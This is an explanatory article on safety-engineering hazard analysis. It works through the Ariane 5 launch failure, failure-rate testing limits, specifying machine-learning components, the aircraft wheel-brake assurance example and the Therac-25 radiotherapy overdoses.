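# Hazard analysis and failure-propagation assurance for machine-learning systems

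## What hazard analysis is for, and why learned software is hard to specify

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies how a system could hurt people or destroy property before it does. Engineers use it on aircraft, reactors, railways, cars and medical devices. They turn its results into written requirements, build and test the product against them, and have someone sign off on the outcome. The practice was developed for machines whose functions had all been written down. It is poorly suited to machine learning because a learned component gets its behaviour from data rather than from a written specification.

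### One accident and its vocabulary

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European space launcher, veered off its path about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the causes backwards from the launcher's destruction. They are given here in the order they occurred.

The launcher carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate its orientation and velocity. Both ran software taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards, but it kept running for some 40 seconds of flight because on Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A variable tied to that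 velocity grew too large for the code that converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. The standby unit's computer raised an error and shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and left a diagnostic bit pattern on the data line. The main computer treated the pattern as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not happened. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and broke up.

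A *loss* is an outcome that engineers try to prevent, such as death, injury or, here, the destruction of equipment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable. Ariane was in a hazardous state once it flew without valid attitude data, and this led to its destruction in the dense air at 4,000 metres. Designers cannot control the air, so they try to keep the system out of the hazardous state.

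A *failure* occurs when a component no longer does what its specification requires, but this definition is hard to apply to Ariane. The units failed because they stopped supplying attitude data, which was their job. But their specification also required the processor to shut down after any exception, so the shutdown was compliant, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board could describe the units as "still healthy" when they switched off. Engineers use *functional insufficiency* for a related problem, common with learned components, in which a component works exactly as built but its design is not good enough for some situation.

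The failure came from a *systematic fault*, a flaw in design or specification that causes a failure whenever the same conditions recur. Electropedia, the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines a *systematic failure* (2014) as one tied deterministically to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacture, procedures or documents. *Failures and Failure Classification* (Lundteigen and Rausand), citing the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, defines a random hardware failure as one that results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. A second unit protects well against random failures because two units seldom wear out at the same moment, but an identical unit gives no protection against a systematic fault because it has the same flaw. The Board blamed the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

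*Verification* checks that a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks that the specification is right for the purpose. The supplier had rigorously tested the inertial units for harsher environments than Ariane 5 would impose. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so no equipment test used it. The project had also planned to include real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

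*Traceability* is a recorded link from each hazard to a requirement, to the design or code that meets it, and to the test that checks it. Ariane's developers had found seven variables at risk of this kind of error. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80 per cent, and reasoned that physical limits or a wide margin kept the other three safe. That reasoning was wrong for the variable tied to horizontal velocity, and the source code did not mention it, so an outside reviewer had little chance of catching the mistake. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision. The Board otherwise praised the programme's documents for their completeness and traceability.

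### Three directions of analysis

Analysts can work down from a loss by listing the hazards that could cause it, then the combinations of events that could produce each hazard, usually drawn as a fault tree. On Ariane, losing all attitude data required both units to stop, which looks very unlikely unless one cause could stop both. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, counts several failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show they are independent, and it allows no single failure to cause a catastrophe.

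Analysts can also start from the sources of energy that could injure someone, such as pressure, heat, radiation or motion, and ask what keeps each one from reaching a person. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with learned parts, borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it is less likely to burst, but they can also make it more dangerous, because if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A relief valve keeps the pressure down even if the walls are thin.

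The remaining direction is to work up from component failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each way a part can fail and traces the effect through the system. For a learned model, *Safety* recommends asking how a prediction may be wrong and which hazards could follow. Ariane shows how such a list can mislead, because an entry that pairs "inertial unit stops" with "switch to the other unit" looks complete. Teams therefore often combine directions, but even then no technique guarantees that they have found every hazard.

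### Why software gets a grade of rigour

Software does not wear out. If a given input makes a program fail, the same input will make it fail every time, so IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that probability still applies, because a deterministic program may receive its inputs at random, in which case its failures are random too. In principle, a tester can run the software for a long time and estimate a failure rate. If the developers then change the code, the result is a new item with no operating history.

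The strictest safety targets are hard to verify by testing because the tests would have to run for so long. The FAA expects a catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The top grade in IEC 61508, for functions in continuous use, allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, so t = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

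Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded on similar grounds that statistical testing cannot establish such rates, for ordinary or fault-tolerant software. At the lowest grade of IEC 61508, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the same calculation gives 300,000 hours, which a hundred machines can run in about four months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how low a failure rate statistical testing can establish. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case and warns that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk there. That is a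 fair complaint, but it does not make the strictest rates testable. Test hours also count only if the inputs resemble those in service. Ariane 4 had flown with the same type of inertial unit and never had this failure, but that record was not evidence of safety for a launcher with a different trajectory.

Standards therefore call for rigorous development, with the degree of rigour set by an *assurance level* that depends on how severe the consequences of an error are. Aviation calls this level a DAL, general industry a SIL and the car industry an ASIL. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing can be enough for simple systems. For complex systems, there are too many tests to run or nobody can determine every state the system might enter, so developers instead use planned, systematic work to show that they have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C,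 the aviation software standard, sets out this work as tasks for each level. An assurance level reflects how thoroughly developers looked for mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence of how rarely the code will fail. The approach also depends on having a requirement to check the code against.

### What takes the place of a specification

A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour developers fit to data by machine learning instead of writing it as rules. For example, to train a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images, people draw a box around each pedestrian in a large set of pictures, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network to reduce its errors on those pictures. (The measure of error is called a "loss function", which is unrelated to loss in the safety sense.) The errors rarely reach zero, and even if they did, the network could still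 make errors on new pictures.

Developers of a learned pedestrian detector supply training examples instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the report of a US expert committee, these examples are the specification, and "this specification will always be incomplete". Developers cannot collect every camera image in combination with every laser scanner reading. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. The committee uses "between" informally and notes that some algorithms have inherent difficulty behaving this way.

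Researchers can write small pieces of the missing specification formally. The usual one is robustness, which *Safety* defines as follows: for a model f, a distance measure d and a small limit ε, if d(x, x′) < ε, then f(x) = f(x′). In other words, a slight change to the picture must not change the answer. The formula is exact but contains nothing about pedestrians, so a network that answered "no pedestrian" to every picture would satisfy it. A network that does tell pedestrians from lamp posts must violate it somewhere, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary between the two answers. According to the National Academies, proofs of such properties also do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing instead.

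Written specifications are incomplete too, as Ariane's was. It contained no Ariane 5 trajectory, but a reviewer who asked the right question could have found that gap in an afternoon. A gap in a million training images is much harder to find. Sensor data have so many dimensions that every input is far from every other, as the National Academies explain, so "coverage" is hard to define. Many projects also train on data collected for another purpose.

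The committee proposes writing requirements for the data. Designers divide the *operational domain*, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, into scenarios such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. For each scenario, they state how much data the component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. They train on a first batch, plot accuracy against the quantity of data, and estimate how much more they need to reach a target. A separate verification team draws up its own data requirements, and agreement between the teams is evidence that the requirements are sound. Reviewers again have requirements they can read and sign, but these don't state what the component must do with a picture that nobody collected.

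A National Academies committee finds that learned components have significant error rates even with good data, partly because sensors miss things and partly because the method is statistical. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. It can also pick up incidental features of the data, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The committee compares the 5 per cent error that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ required of critical subsystems, and calls the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose, because one figure is per image and the usual aviation target is per hour, and a single misread frame need not endanger anyone if the next frame corrects it. Still, on the committee's own terms, a network ten times better would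 remain several million times short, so the difference in units does not change the conclusion. The committee therefore recommends designing the rest of the system to allow for errors and act cautiously, for instance by slowing down when the camera cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. This requires each component to report its uncertainty accurately. If it gives 99 per cent confidence that a pedestrian will go to one of several places, that must prove right 99 times in 100.

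Novelty is harder to handle. Many of these systems work in what the National Academies committee calls open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even within the operational domain. Such a system needs a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, but networks learn only the features that their training task requires. If a new object differs from known ones in some respect that never varied in the training data, the detector may miss it. The committee also wants an "outer loop" in which developers collect novel cases and retrain the system. This is sensible engineering, but it complicates certification because each retrained version has to be verified again.

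Some of these assumptions cannot be checked before deployment. Engineers can hold back a set of unfamiliar objects during development and measure how many the detector catches. The measurement is valid only if those objects are representative of the ones the system will meet later, and no test before release can establish that. Collecting more examples does not solve the problem, because a developer who collects a novel input will usually train on it, and then it is no longer novel. The same doubt applies to the detector that decides whether the system is still inside its operational domain, although the committee thinks independent test teams can reduce it there. These findings are the committee's reasoned judgement rather than experimental results, though the point about future novelties hardly needs experimental support.

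None of this shows that a system with a learned part must be unsafe. *Safety* treats every learned model as an unreliable component and argues that engineers can build safe systems from such components, as they long have from unreliable hardware. The cases here test whether engineers can also demonstrate that safety to somebody else. Conventional assurance links a hazard to a requirement that guards against it, then to an implementation, a test, and a signature. When one part of the system is learned, the requirement and the test look like the weakest links. The hazard should be the least affected, since analysts can name a collision without understanding the network that failed to prevent it.

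Three conventional cases come first, to show how the chain works and where it is hard to apply. The first learned case is the one with the most fully specified behaviour, an aircraft collision-avoidance function for which a table already gives the outputs a network should reproduce.

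## Aircraft wheel brakes: from a named hazard to certified code

Wheel brakes are aviation's standard teaching example for hazard analysis. They appear in ARP4761, a set of safety assessment guidelines that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published in 1996 and revised in 2023. A companion document, ARP4754, covers the development process around that assessment. The FAA accepts both as one way to show that a design meets its regulations, though neither is law. SAE's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, released in 2011, applies the development process to the same brakes at three levels: the aircraft, the brake system and the computer that controls the brakes. The example finishes each level before starting the next, but SAE notes that real programmes often work on all three at the same time.

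Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system*, describe an imaginary airliner with 300 to 350 seats, flights of about five hours and eight braked wheels. Normally a "green" hydraulic pump supplies the pressure, and a computer reads the pedals and controls a valve at each wheel. If the green pressure drops, or the computer's monitor detects invalid commands from the computer, a selector valve switches to a "blue" circuit, where the pedals work the valves mechanically. If the blue pump fails too, an accumulator (a reservoir of pressurized fluid) holds enough to stop the aircraft. The computer also releases the brake on any wheel that skids.

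### From a function to a severity class

The first step is a *functional hazard assessment*. Analysts begin with what the aircraft must do, so they can start before anyone has chosen a pump or written any code. For each function, they identify how it could be lost or go wrong, in which phase of flight, and how that would affect the aircraft and the people in it. *AADL Fault Modeling and Analysis Within an ARP4761 Safety Assessment* (Delange, Feiler and colleagues, 2014) models five ways that slowing the aircraft with its wheel brakes can fail: total loss with a warning to the crew, total loss without one, partial loss, loss on one side, and braking that nobody commanded. Without a warning, the crew discover a total loss when they press the pedals during a landing or an abandoned take-off.

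Analysts then give each failure condition a severity class, which sets both a probability target and an assurance level.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit on average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B |
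| Major | Much heavier crew workload, discomfort or minor injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload, inconvenience | Usually none | D |
| No effect | None | None | E |

The strictest figure comes from a rough calculation. Regulators found in accident records that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the system-caused rate equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Because the hundred was a round number, the target is a reasonable convention rather than a measured threshold.

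In SAE's example, the assessment leads to numbered requirements. Under S18-WBS-R-0321, loss of all wheel braking must be "extremely remote", which Bozzano and colleagues define as a probability of around 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less, but above 10⁻⁹. The limit for uncommanded braking of all the wheels depends on when it happens. Below a speed called V1, pilots can still abandon a take-off, so the limit is again "extremely remote". Above V1 they have to fly, and braking may leave too little runway, so S18-WBS-R-0324 requires uncommanded braking to be "extremely improbable", at 10⁻⁹ or less.

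*Model-Based Safety Analysis* (Joshi, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2006) gives ARP4761's figure for total loss of braking as 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, which is equivalent to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour over a five-hour flight. Severity and likelihood labels also need checking. The model by Delange and colleagues rates unwarned loss of braking as "hazardous" in severity and "extremely improbable" in likelihood, a term that belongs with the catastrophic class. The mismatch errs on the strict side, but a reviewer tracing the hazard to its target should question it.

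### Fault-tree arithmetic

Analysts then carry out a preliminary system safety assessment to work out whether a proposed design could meet the targets. Their main tool is the fault tree. The event they want to prevent is at the top, and the events that could cause it are below, joined by gates. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs occur, so analysts multiply the probabilities, provided the inputs are independent. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any input occurs. For two independent inputs with probabilities p and q, the probability of this is p + q − pq, which analysts approximate as p + q when the events are rare.

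Here is a small tree with invented figures, each a probability per flight:

```
Loss of all wheel braking (OR)
├── Shared valve jams shut ............ 1e-8
└── All three supplies fail (AND) ..... 1e-10
    ├── Green supply fails ............ 1e-4
    ├── Blue supply fails ............. 1e-4
    └── Accumulator fails ............. 1e-2
```

A *minimal cut set* is a group of events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two. One contains all three supply failures, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻¹⁰. The other contains only the valve failure, with a probability of 10⁻⁸. The total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁸, and the valve accounts for 99 per cent of it. Making every supply ten times more reliable would reduce the total by only about 1 per cent.

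That total is well below the target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. If the top event were catastrophic, the limit for a five-hour flight would be 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the design would exceed it. The design would also break the FAA's rule against single failures that cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the valve is to fail.

The accumulator's figure is high because it can fail without anyone noticing. If a part fails at rate λ and mechanics check it every T hours, the chance that it is broken at any given moment is about λT/2. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and a check every 2,000 hours, that is 10⁻². Checking twice as often halves that probability. A fault tree can therefore produce a maintenance requirement as well as a design requirement.

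The multiplication is unreliable because the three supplies may not fail independently. If 1 per cent of the green supply's failures have a cause that also disables the other two, such as a burst tyre that cuts all three lines, this adds a cut set with a probability of 10⁻⁶. That is ten thousand times the product under the AND gate and enough to miss the target. ARP4761 therefore includes a separate common cause analysis. Analysts check each compartment of the aircraft for events that would disable everything in it. They also consider outside events, such as bird strikes and engine bursts, and look for design or manufacturing errors that redundant parts share.

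The top event in SAE's own fault tree is the loss of all wheel braking without warning. As Delange and colleagues describe it, this requires the normal, alternate and emergency systems all to fail, and the tree assumes the emergency system has already failed. This assumption is cautious because the emergency system's accumulator then does not lower the calculated probability of the top event.

Bozzano and colleagues report that SAE's fault trees give a probability of 3.30 × 10⁻⁵ for loss of the green hydraulic system and 2.17 × 10⁻⁴ for loss of one brake computer. If losing that computer meant losing the brakes, the design would miss its target for total loss of braking by a factor of more than 400. If there were two computers and they failed independently, the probability of losing both would be about 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The example's first design had one computer and one hydraulic circuit, and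 the engineers added a second of each after a preliminary assessment. According to ARP4761, each wheel's brake also has two independent sets of pistons because of the target for total loss.

The figures for smaller parts are less reliable. The team divided the green system's figure among three valves, with slightly more for the most complex one. They subtracted the monitor's share from the computer's figure and split the rest equally among 24 functions, at 9 × 10⁻⁶ each. This is fine for a demonstration, and real programmes also begin with such budgets and give them to suppliers as requirements. But the budgeted figures aren't measurements, so in the later system safety assessment engineers have to replace them with failure rates from an FMEA of the finished parts.

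Two competent analysts can also draw different fault trees for the same system. Joshi and colleagues observe that safety engineers often do, and the published models of these brakes differ in this way. In the model by Delange and colleagues, if the computer, the accumulator and the warning system all fail, the aircraft loses all braking without warning. In the account by Bozzano and colleagues, the pilots would still have the blue pump and the mechanical pedals, so that combination of failures isn't a cut set.

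### What a search of every state found

Both research teams tried to reduce this dependence on judgement with model checking, in which a program checks every reachable state of a mathematical model against a stated rule. Joshi and colleagues' rule was that at least one hydraulic line must deliver pressure when the pilot presses the pedal and no wheel is skidding. With no faults, the model satisfied the rule.

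They then allowed one temporary fault at a time. The rule failed at once, because the brakes lose pressure for a moment when a pump stops. The team gave the system two time steps to recover, but the search found another failure. The green pump fails briefly, the system switches permanently to the blue circuit, and the pump recovers. If a valve in the blue circuit then jams shut, the aircraft has no brakes, although the green circuit is healthy and only one part is faulty at that moment. The rule held when the researchers allowed only one fault in total since the start, which means that the brakes in the model can survive any single failure but not every pair.

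The researchers point out that their proof excludes skidding, so the rule still counts as satisfied if the computer wrongly detects a skid and releases the brakes. They also had to guess what the selector valve does when both circuits have pressure, because their source, ARP4761, left this unclear.

Bozzano and colleagues found a flaw in the accumulator's position. One requirement placed it on the blue line, downstream of the selector valve, and another prohibited the alternate brakes from operating while the normal ones were in use. These requirements conflict because the accumulator discharges into the alternate brakes when the blue pump loses pressure, even if the green circuit is working. An accumulator that fails open could brake the wheels without a command. In SAE's example, engineers discover the flaw by simulation in the third version of the design and move the accumulator upstream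 in the fourth, but Bozzano and colleagues showed that the second version already had it.

The second version had passed every check, and the search exposed the conflict only after the team added the rule that the two brake circuits must not operate together. An exhaustive proof covers only the stated rules and the model as built. This model gave the accumulator an unlimited reserve and left out the phases of flight. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* goes further, arguing that ARP4761 is too limited for software-intensive aircraft, and applies a different method, STPA, to the same brakes.

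### Allocating assurance levels

The fault tree gives failure probabilities for pumps, valves and circuit boards, but the brake computer's program gets an assurance level instead. Engineers base the initial level on the worst failure condition the program could contribute to. Loss of all braking is hazardous, which calls for level B, while uncommanded braking after V1 is catastrophic and calls for level A. The program could contribute to either, so it starts at level A.

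ARP4754 relaxes its requirements if two independent parts would both need to contain errors to cause a catastrophe. The developer may build one part to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. A unit that calculates brake commands and a separate monitor that checks them might qualify.

The two channels must be developed independently, because channels that run the same program share its mistakes, as Ariane's two inertial units did. Squaring 2.17 × 10⁻⁴ is therefore reasonable for worn-out hardware but wrong for a programming error. In SAE's example, the engineers replaced two separate computers with one dual-channel unit because it was cheaper and easier to install and maintain. The loss of separation needs checking for its effect on random failures, but it doesn't change the risk from a shared programming error, because two separate computers running the same program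 would share the error too.

### From requirement to tested code

DO-178C applies once the system's engineers have given the software its requirements. Developers refine these into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. Traceability must run in both directions. A reviewer can start from S18-WBS-R-0324 and find the software requirements, code and tests that keep the brakes off after V1, which reveals any requirement that was never implemented. Reviewers can also trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it, so they can spot code that no requirement calls for.

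Some requirements have no parent requirement, because developers add them to make a design work. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and developers must send them back to the safety engineers for assessment because they can introduce hazards. The accumulator's position, for example, was a derived requirement at system level that looked like a plumbing detail but created a route to uncommanded braking.

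At level A, many of the checks also need *independence*, meaning that the person who checks an item did not write it. DO-178B, which DO-178C replaced in 2012, had 65 objectives at level B, the level for hazardous failures, and required independence for 14 of them. Level A, for catastrophic failures, had 66 objectives and required independence for 25.

The one new task is to meet a test-coverage criterion called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A decision is an expression in the code that is true or false, and a condition is one of the simple true-or-false expressions inside it. The tests must make every decision and condition take both values, and must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

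The brake model has a decision that suits the purpose. Leaving out its check for electrical power, the computer applies a brake if the pilot is pressing the pedal AND the wheel is NOT skidding. Two conditions have four combinations, and MC/DC needs three of them:

| Test | Pedal pressed | Wheel skidding | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | No | Release |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Release |

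The output changes between tests 1 and 2, which differ only in the pedal, and between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the skid.

If the programmer typed OR instead of AND, the faulty code would still pass a weaker pair of tests, "pedal, no skid" and "no pedal, skid", even though they make each condition and the decision both true and false. Test 2 catches the error because the faulty code applies the brakes with no pedal pressed and no skid. On a take-off run, that would be uncommanded braking of every wheel, the catastrophic condition at the start of the chain.

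A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests against 1,024. MC/DC is practical because it needs so few tests, but they cover only a sample of the possible combinations.

MC/DC can't reveal something that is missing from the code. If the programmer forgot the skid condition, the decision would have one condition and two tests would cover it. Only a test written from the requirement would show the error. DO-178C therefore requires testers to derive their tests from the requirements and then measure coverage. If some code remains uncovered, they must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose. MC/DC also works only where the logic is in the decisions. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few tests could cover every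 branch and reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

### Who signs for what

Each record supports a narrow claim, and a particular person or group answers for it.

| Record | What it establishes | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment and fault trees | The design meets its targets, if the failures on the list are complete, independent and correctly rated | The manufacturer's safety engineers |
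| Reviews and traces | Every requirement has code, and all the code has a reason to exist | A reviewer, who at level A is usually not the author |
| Test results | The program gave the required output in the cases tried | The verification engineers |
| Coverage report | Those tests exercised the logic in the code | The verification engineers |
| Quality assurance records | The team followed its plans, and the finished product matches its documents | Quality assurance staff with authority independent of the developers |
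| Accomplishment summary | What the developer did, where it departed from the plan and which problems remain open | The developer, for acceptance by the authority |

The authority reviews the developer's plan at the start, samples the records along the way and accepts the summary at the end. It often delegates this work to engineers. It approves the program only as part of a particular aircraft or piece of equipment, so the same code in another aircraft needs a new argument. A similar policy would have required a new argument for the Ariane 4 code reused in Ariane 5.

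The software records do not show that the system requirements were correct. Validating those requirements is part of the system-level ARP4754 process, so a wrong requirement can still be carried through software development with every signature in place.

### Why testing cannot replace the records

Testing the finished brakes, though simpler, would take too long to show that they meet their failure-rate targets. By the earlier estimate of about 3/λ failure-free hours, even the hazardous target of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours. A fleet of a thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to accumulate them, while carrying passengers. For the catastrophic target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same fleet would need a thousand years.

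Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what can be predicted from a period of operation without failures. If an assessor considers every failure rate equally plausible before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failing. An assessor with better prior evidence can reach a stronger conclusion, but no feasible test can justify believing in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour unless the assessor nearly believed it beforehand.

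Having two teams write different programs for the two brake channels doesn't avoid the testing problem. Butler and Finelli objected that testing each program to 10⁻⁵ and multiplying the results assumes the programs fail independently, and that showing independence at the required level would take as much testing as the original problem. Teams working from the same requirement can also misread it in the same way.

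Critics of DO-178C object that it replaces a measurement nobody can make with paperwork that doesn't measure the same thing. They are right, and the standard itself states that a software level does not imply a failure rate and that safety engineers may not use the level to derive one for a fault tree. The severity table pairs probabilities with software levels by agreement, and no experiment has established that level A code fails less than once in a billion hours.

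Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby developed a reasonable reply. Process evidence may be poor support for a failure rate but better support for the claim that the program contains no dangerous faults. If an assessor gives that claim a probability p, the chance of never seeing a dangerous failure is at least p, however long the fleet flies. The thousand airliners above would fly about 90 million hours in a thirty-year life. At the target rate for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of no failure in that time is e^(−0.09), or about 91 per cent. So an assessor who is 91 per cent confident that the program has no dangerous faults can be at least as confident that the fleet will never have a dangerous failure as if the program just met that target.

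Reviews, traces and tests might plausibly support a figure like 91 per cent, which makes the practice look less like ritual. But nobody has measured p for level A software either, and a programming fault would be present in all thousand aircraft, whereas a random failure would probably strike only one. The claim also covers only departures from the requirements. If the accumulator's position had been a software requirement, a program that met every requirement would still have contained the flaw.

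## The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine: tracing the energy that can injure

The brake engineers began with a list of functions, and every later check could miss a hazard that wasn't on it. *Energy trace and barrier analysis* starts instead from the energy in a machine. An analyst who knows where the energy is and what holds it back can find many hazards without knowing how the software makes its decisions. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, illustrates the method well because the machine's drawings showed more about the danger than its fault tree did.

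### Energy, path, barrier, target

The idea of tracing energy comes from injury research. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* treats energy as the agent of injury, just as a microbe is the agent of a disease. The agent is mechanical energy in falls and crashes, heat in burns, and ionizing radiation in radiation damage. In *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, Haddon (1973) used this idea to list ways to intervene. *Tools to Assess and Reduce Injury Risk (Part 1)* summarizes the first of these, in order, as eliminating the hazard, reducing its amount, preventing its release, changing its rate or spatial distribution, separating it from people in space or time, and putting a barrier between it and people.

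The management oversight and risk tree, or MORT, brought the idea into industrial safety. W. G. Johnson, a retired general manager of the US National Safety Council, developed it in a study funded by a predecessor of the US Department of Energy. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis*, MORT defines an incident as an unwanted flow of energy. The incident becomes an accident if the barriers are inadequate and the energy strikes a person or object.

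Primatech's *A Novel Hard Analysis Method*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, describes a close relative of the method. The steps are roughly these:

1. List every form of energy in the system, where it is and how much there is.
2. Trace the paths by which it could reach a person or object.
3. Name whatever contains the energy, limits it, keeps it away from people or safely removes it.
4. Ask how each barrier could fail, and whether one cause could defeat several.
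5. Decide whether the remaining protection is enough, and add to it if not.

Each energy source gets a row on a worksheet. Primatech recommends treating every barrier as an explicit claim that it works, so a reviewer can ask for evidence.

### The beam and its turntable

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, sold the Therac-25 from late 1982. Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven of the machines. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), is based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

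The machine accelerated electrons into a narrow beam, which in its raw form was dangerous to living tissue. For shallow tumours, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For deep tumours, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a metal target and produced X-rays. These passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened out the dose and absorbed much of it. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror that let the operator aim with ordinary light.

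| Turntable position | Equipment in the path | Intended beam | If the beam is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | Scanning magnets and a dose monitor | Weak, 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV) | A beam at X-ray strength reaches the patient with no target or filter |
| X-ray | Target, filter and a dose monitor | Strong, 25 MeV | A weak beam gives too small a dose |
| Field light | Mirror, no dose monitor | None | A concentrated beam scatters off the mirror and nothing measures it |

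The beam has to reach the patient, so the machine cannot just block it with a barrier. It needs an *interlock*, a device that prevents the beam from starting unless the matching equipment is in place. The older Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the scanning. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for most of these functions and decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's safety hardware.

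The same program set the beam, moved the turntable and checked the turntable's position, so a single programming error could leave nothing between the beam and the patient. An analyst tracing the energy can find this weakness from little more than the drawings, without knowing what the error is.

### Two programming errors

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", returned to the bottom of the screen and switched on the beam. She had triggered a *race condition*, an error in which the result depends on the order in which two concurrent tasks act. Leveson and Turner base their explanation on AECL's description to the FDA, the US medical-device regulator, and say some questions remain unanswered.

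The software stored the chosen mode and energy in a two-byte variable. One task read the first byte to set the beam, and another read the second byte to position the turntable. The beam task then spent about eight seconds setting the bending magnets. It was supposed to check for edits throughout, but it did so only while a certain flag was on, and a subroutine turned the flag off at the end of its first pass. The beam task therefore missed the operator's correction and kept the X-ray settings, while the turntable task read it and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software apparently had no check that compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

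Simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180, in less than a second and on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. An AECL engineer had tried but could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

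The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students started using the machine. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to particular editing sequences. Nobody was hurt because independent protective circuits kept the beam off. The Therac-25 lacked that hardware, and the same error killed two people. The two machines differed in other ways too, but by the standards of accident research this comparison is close to a controlled experiment.

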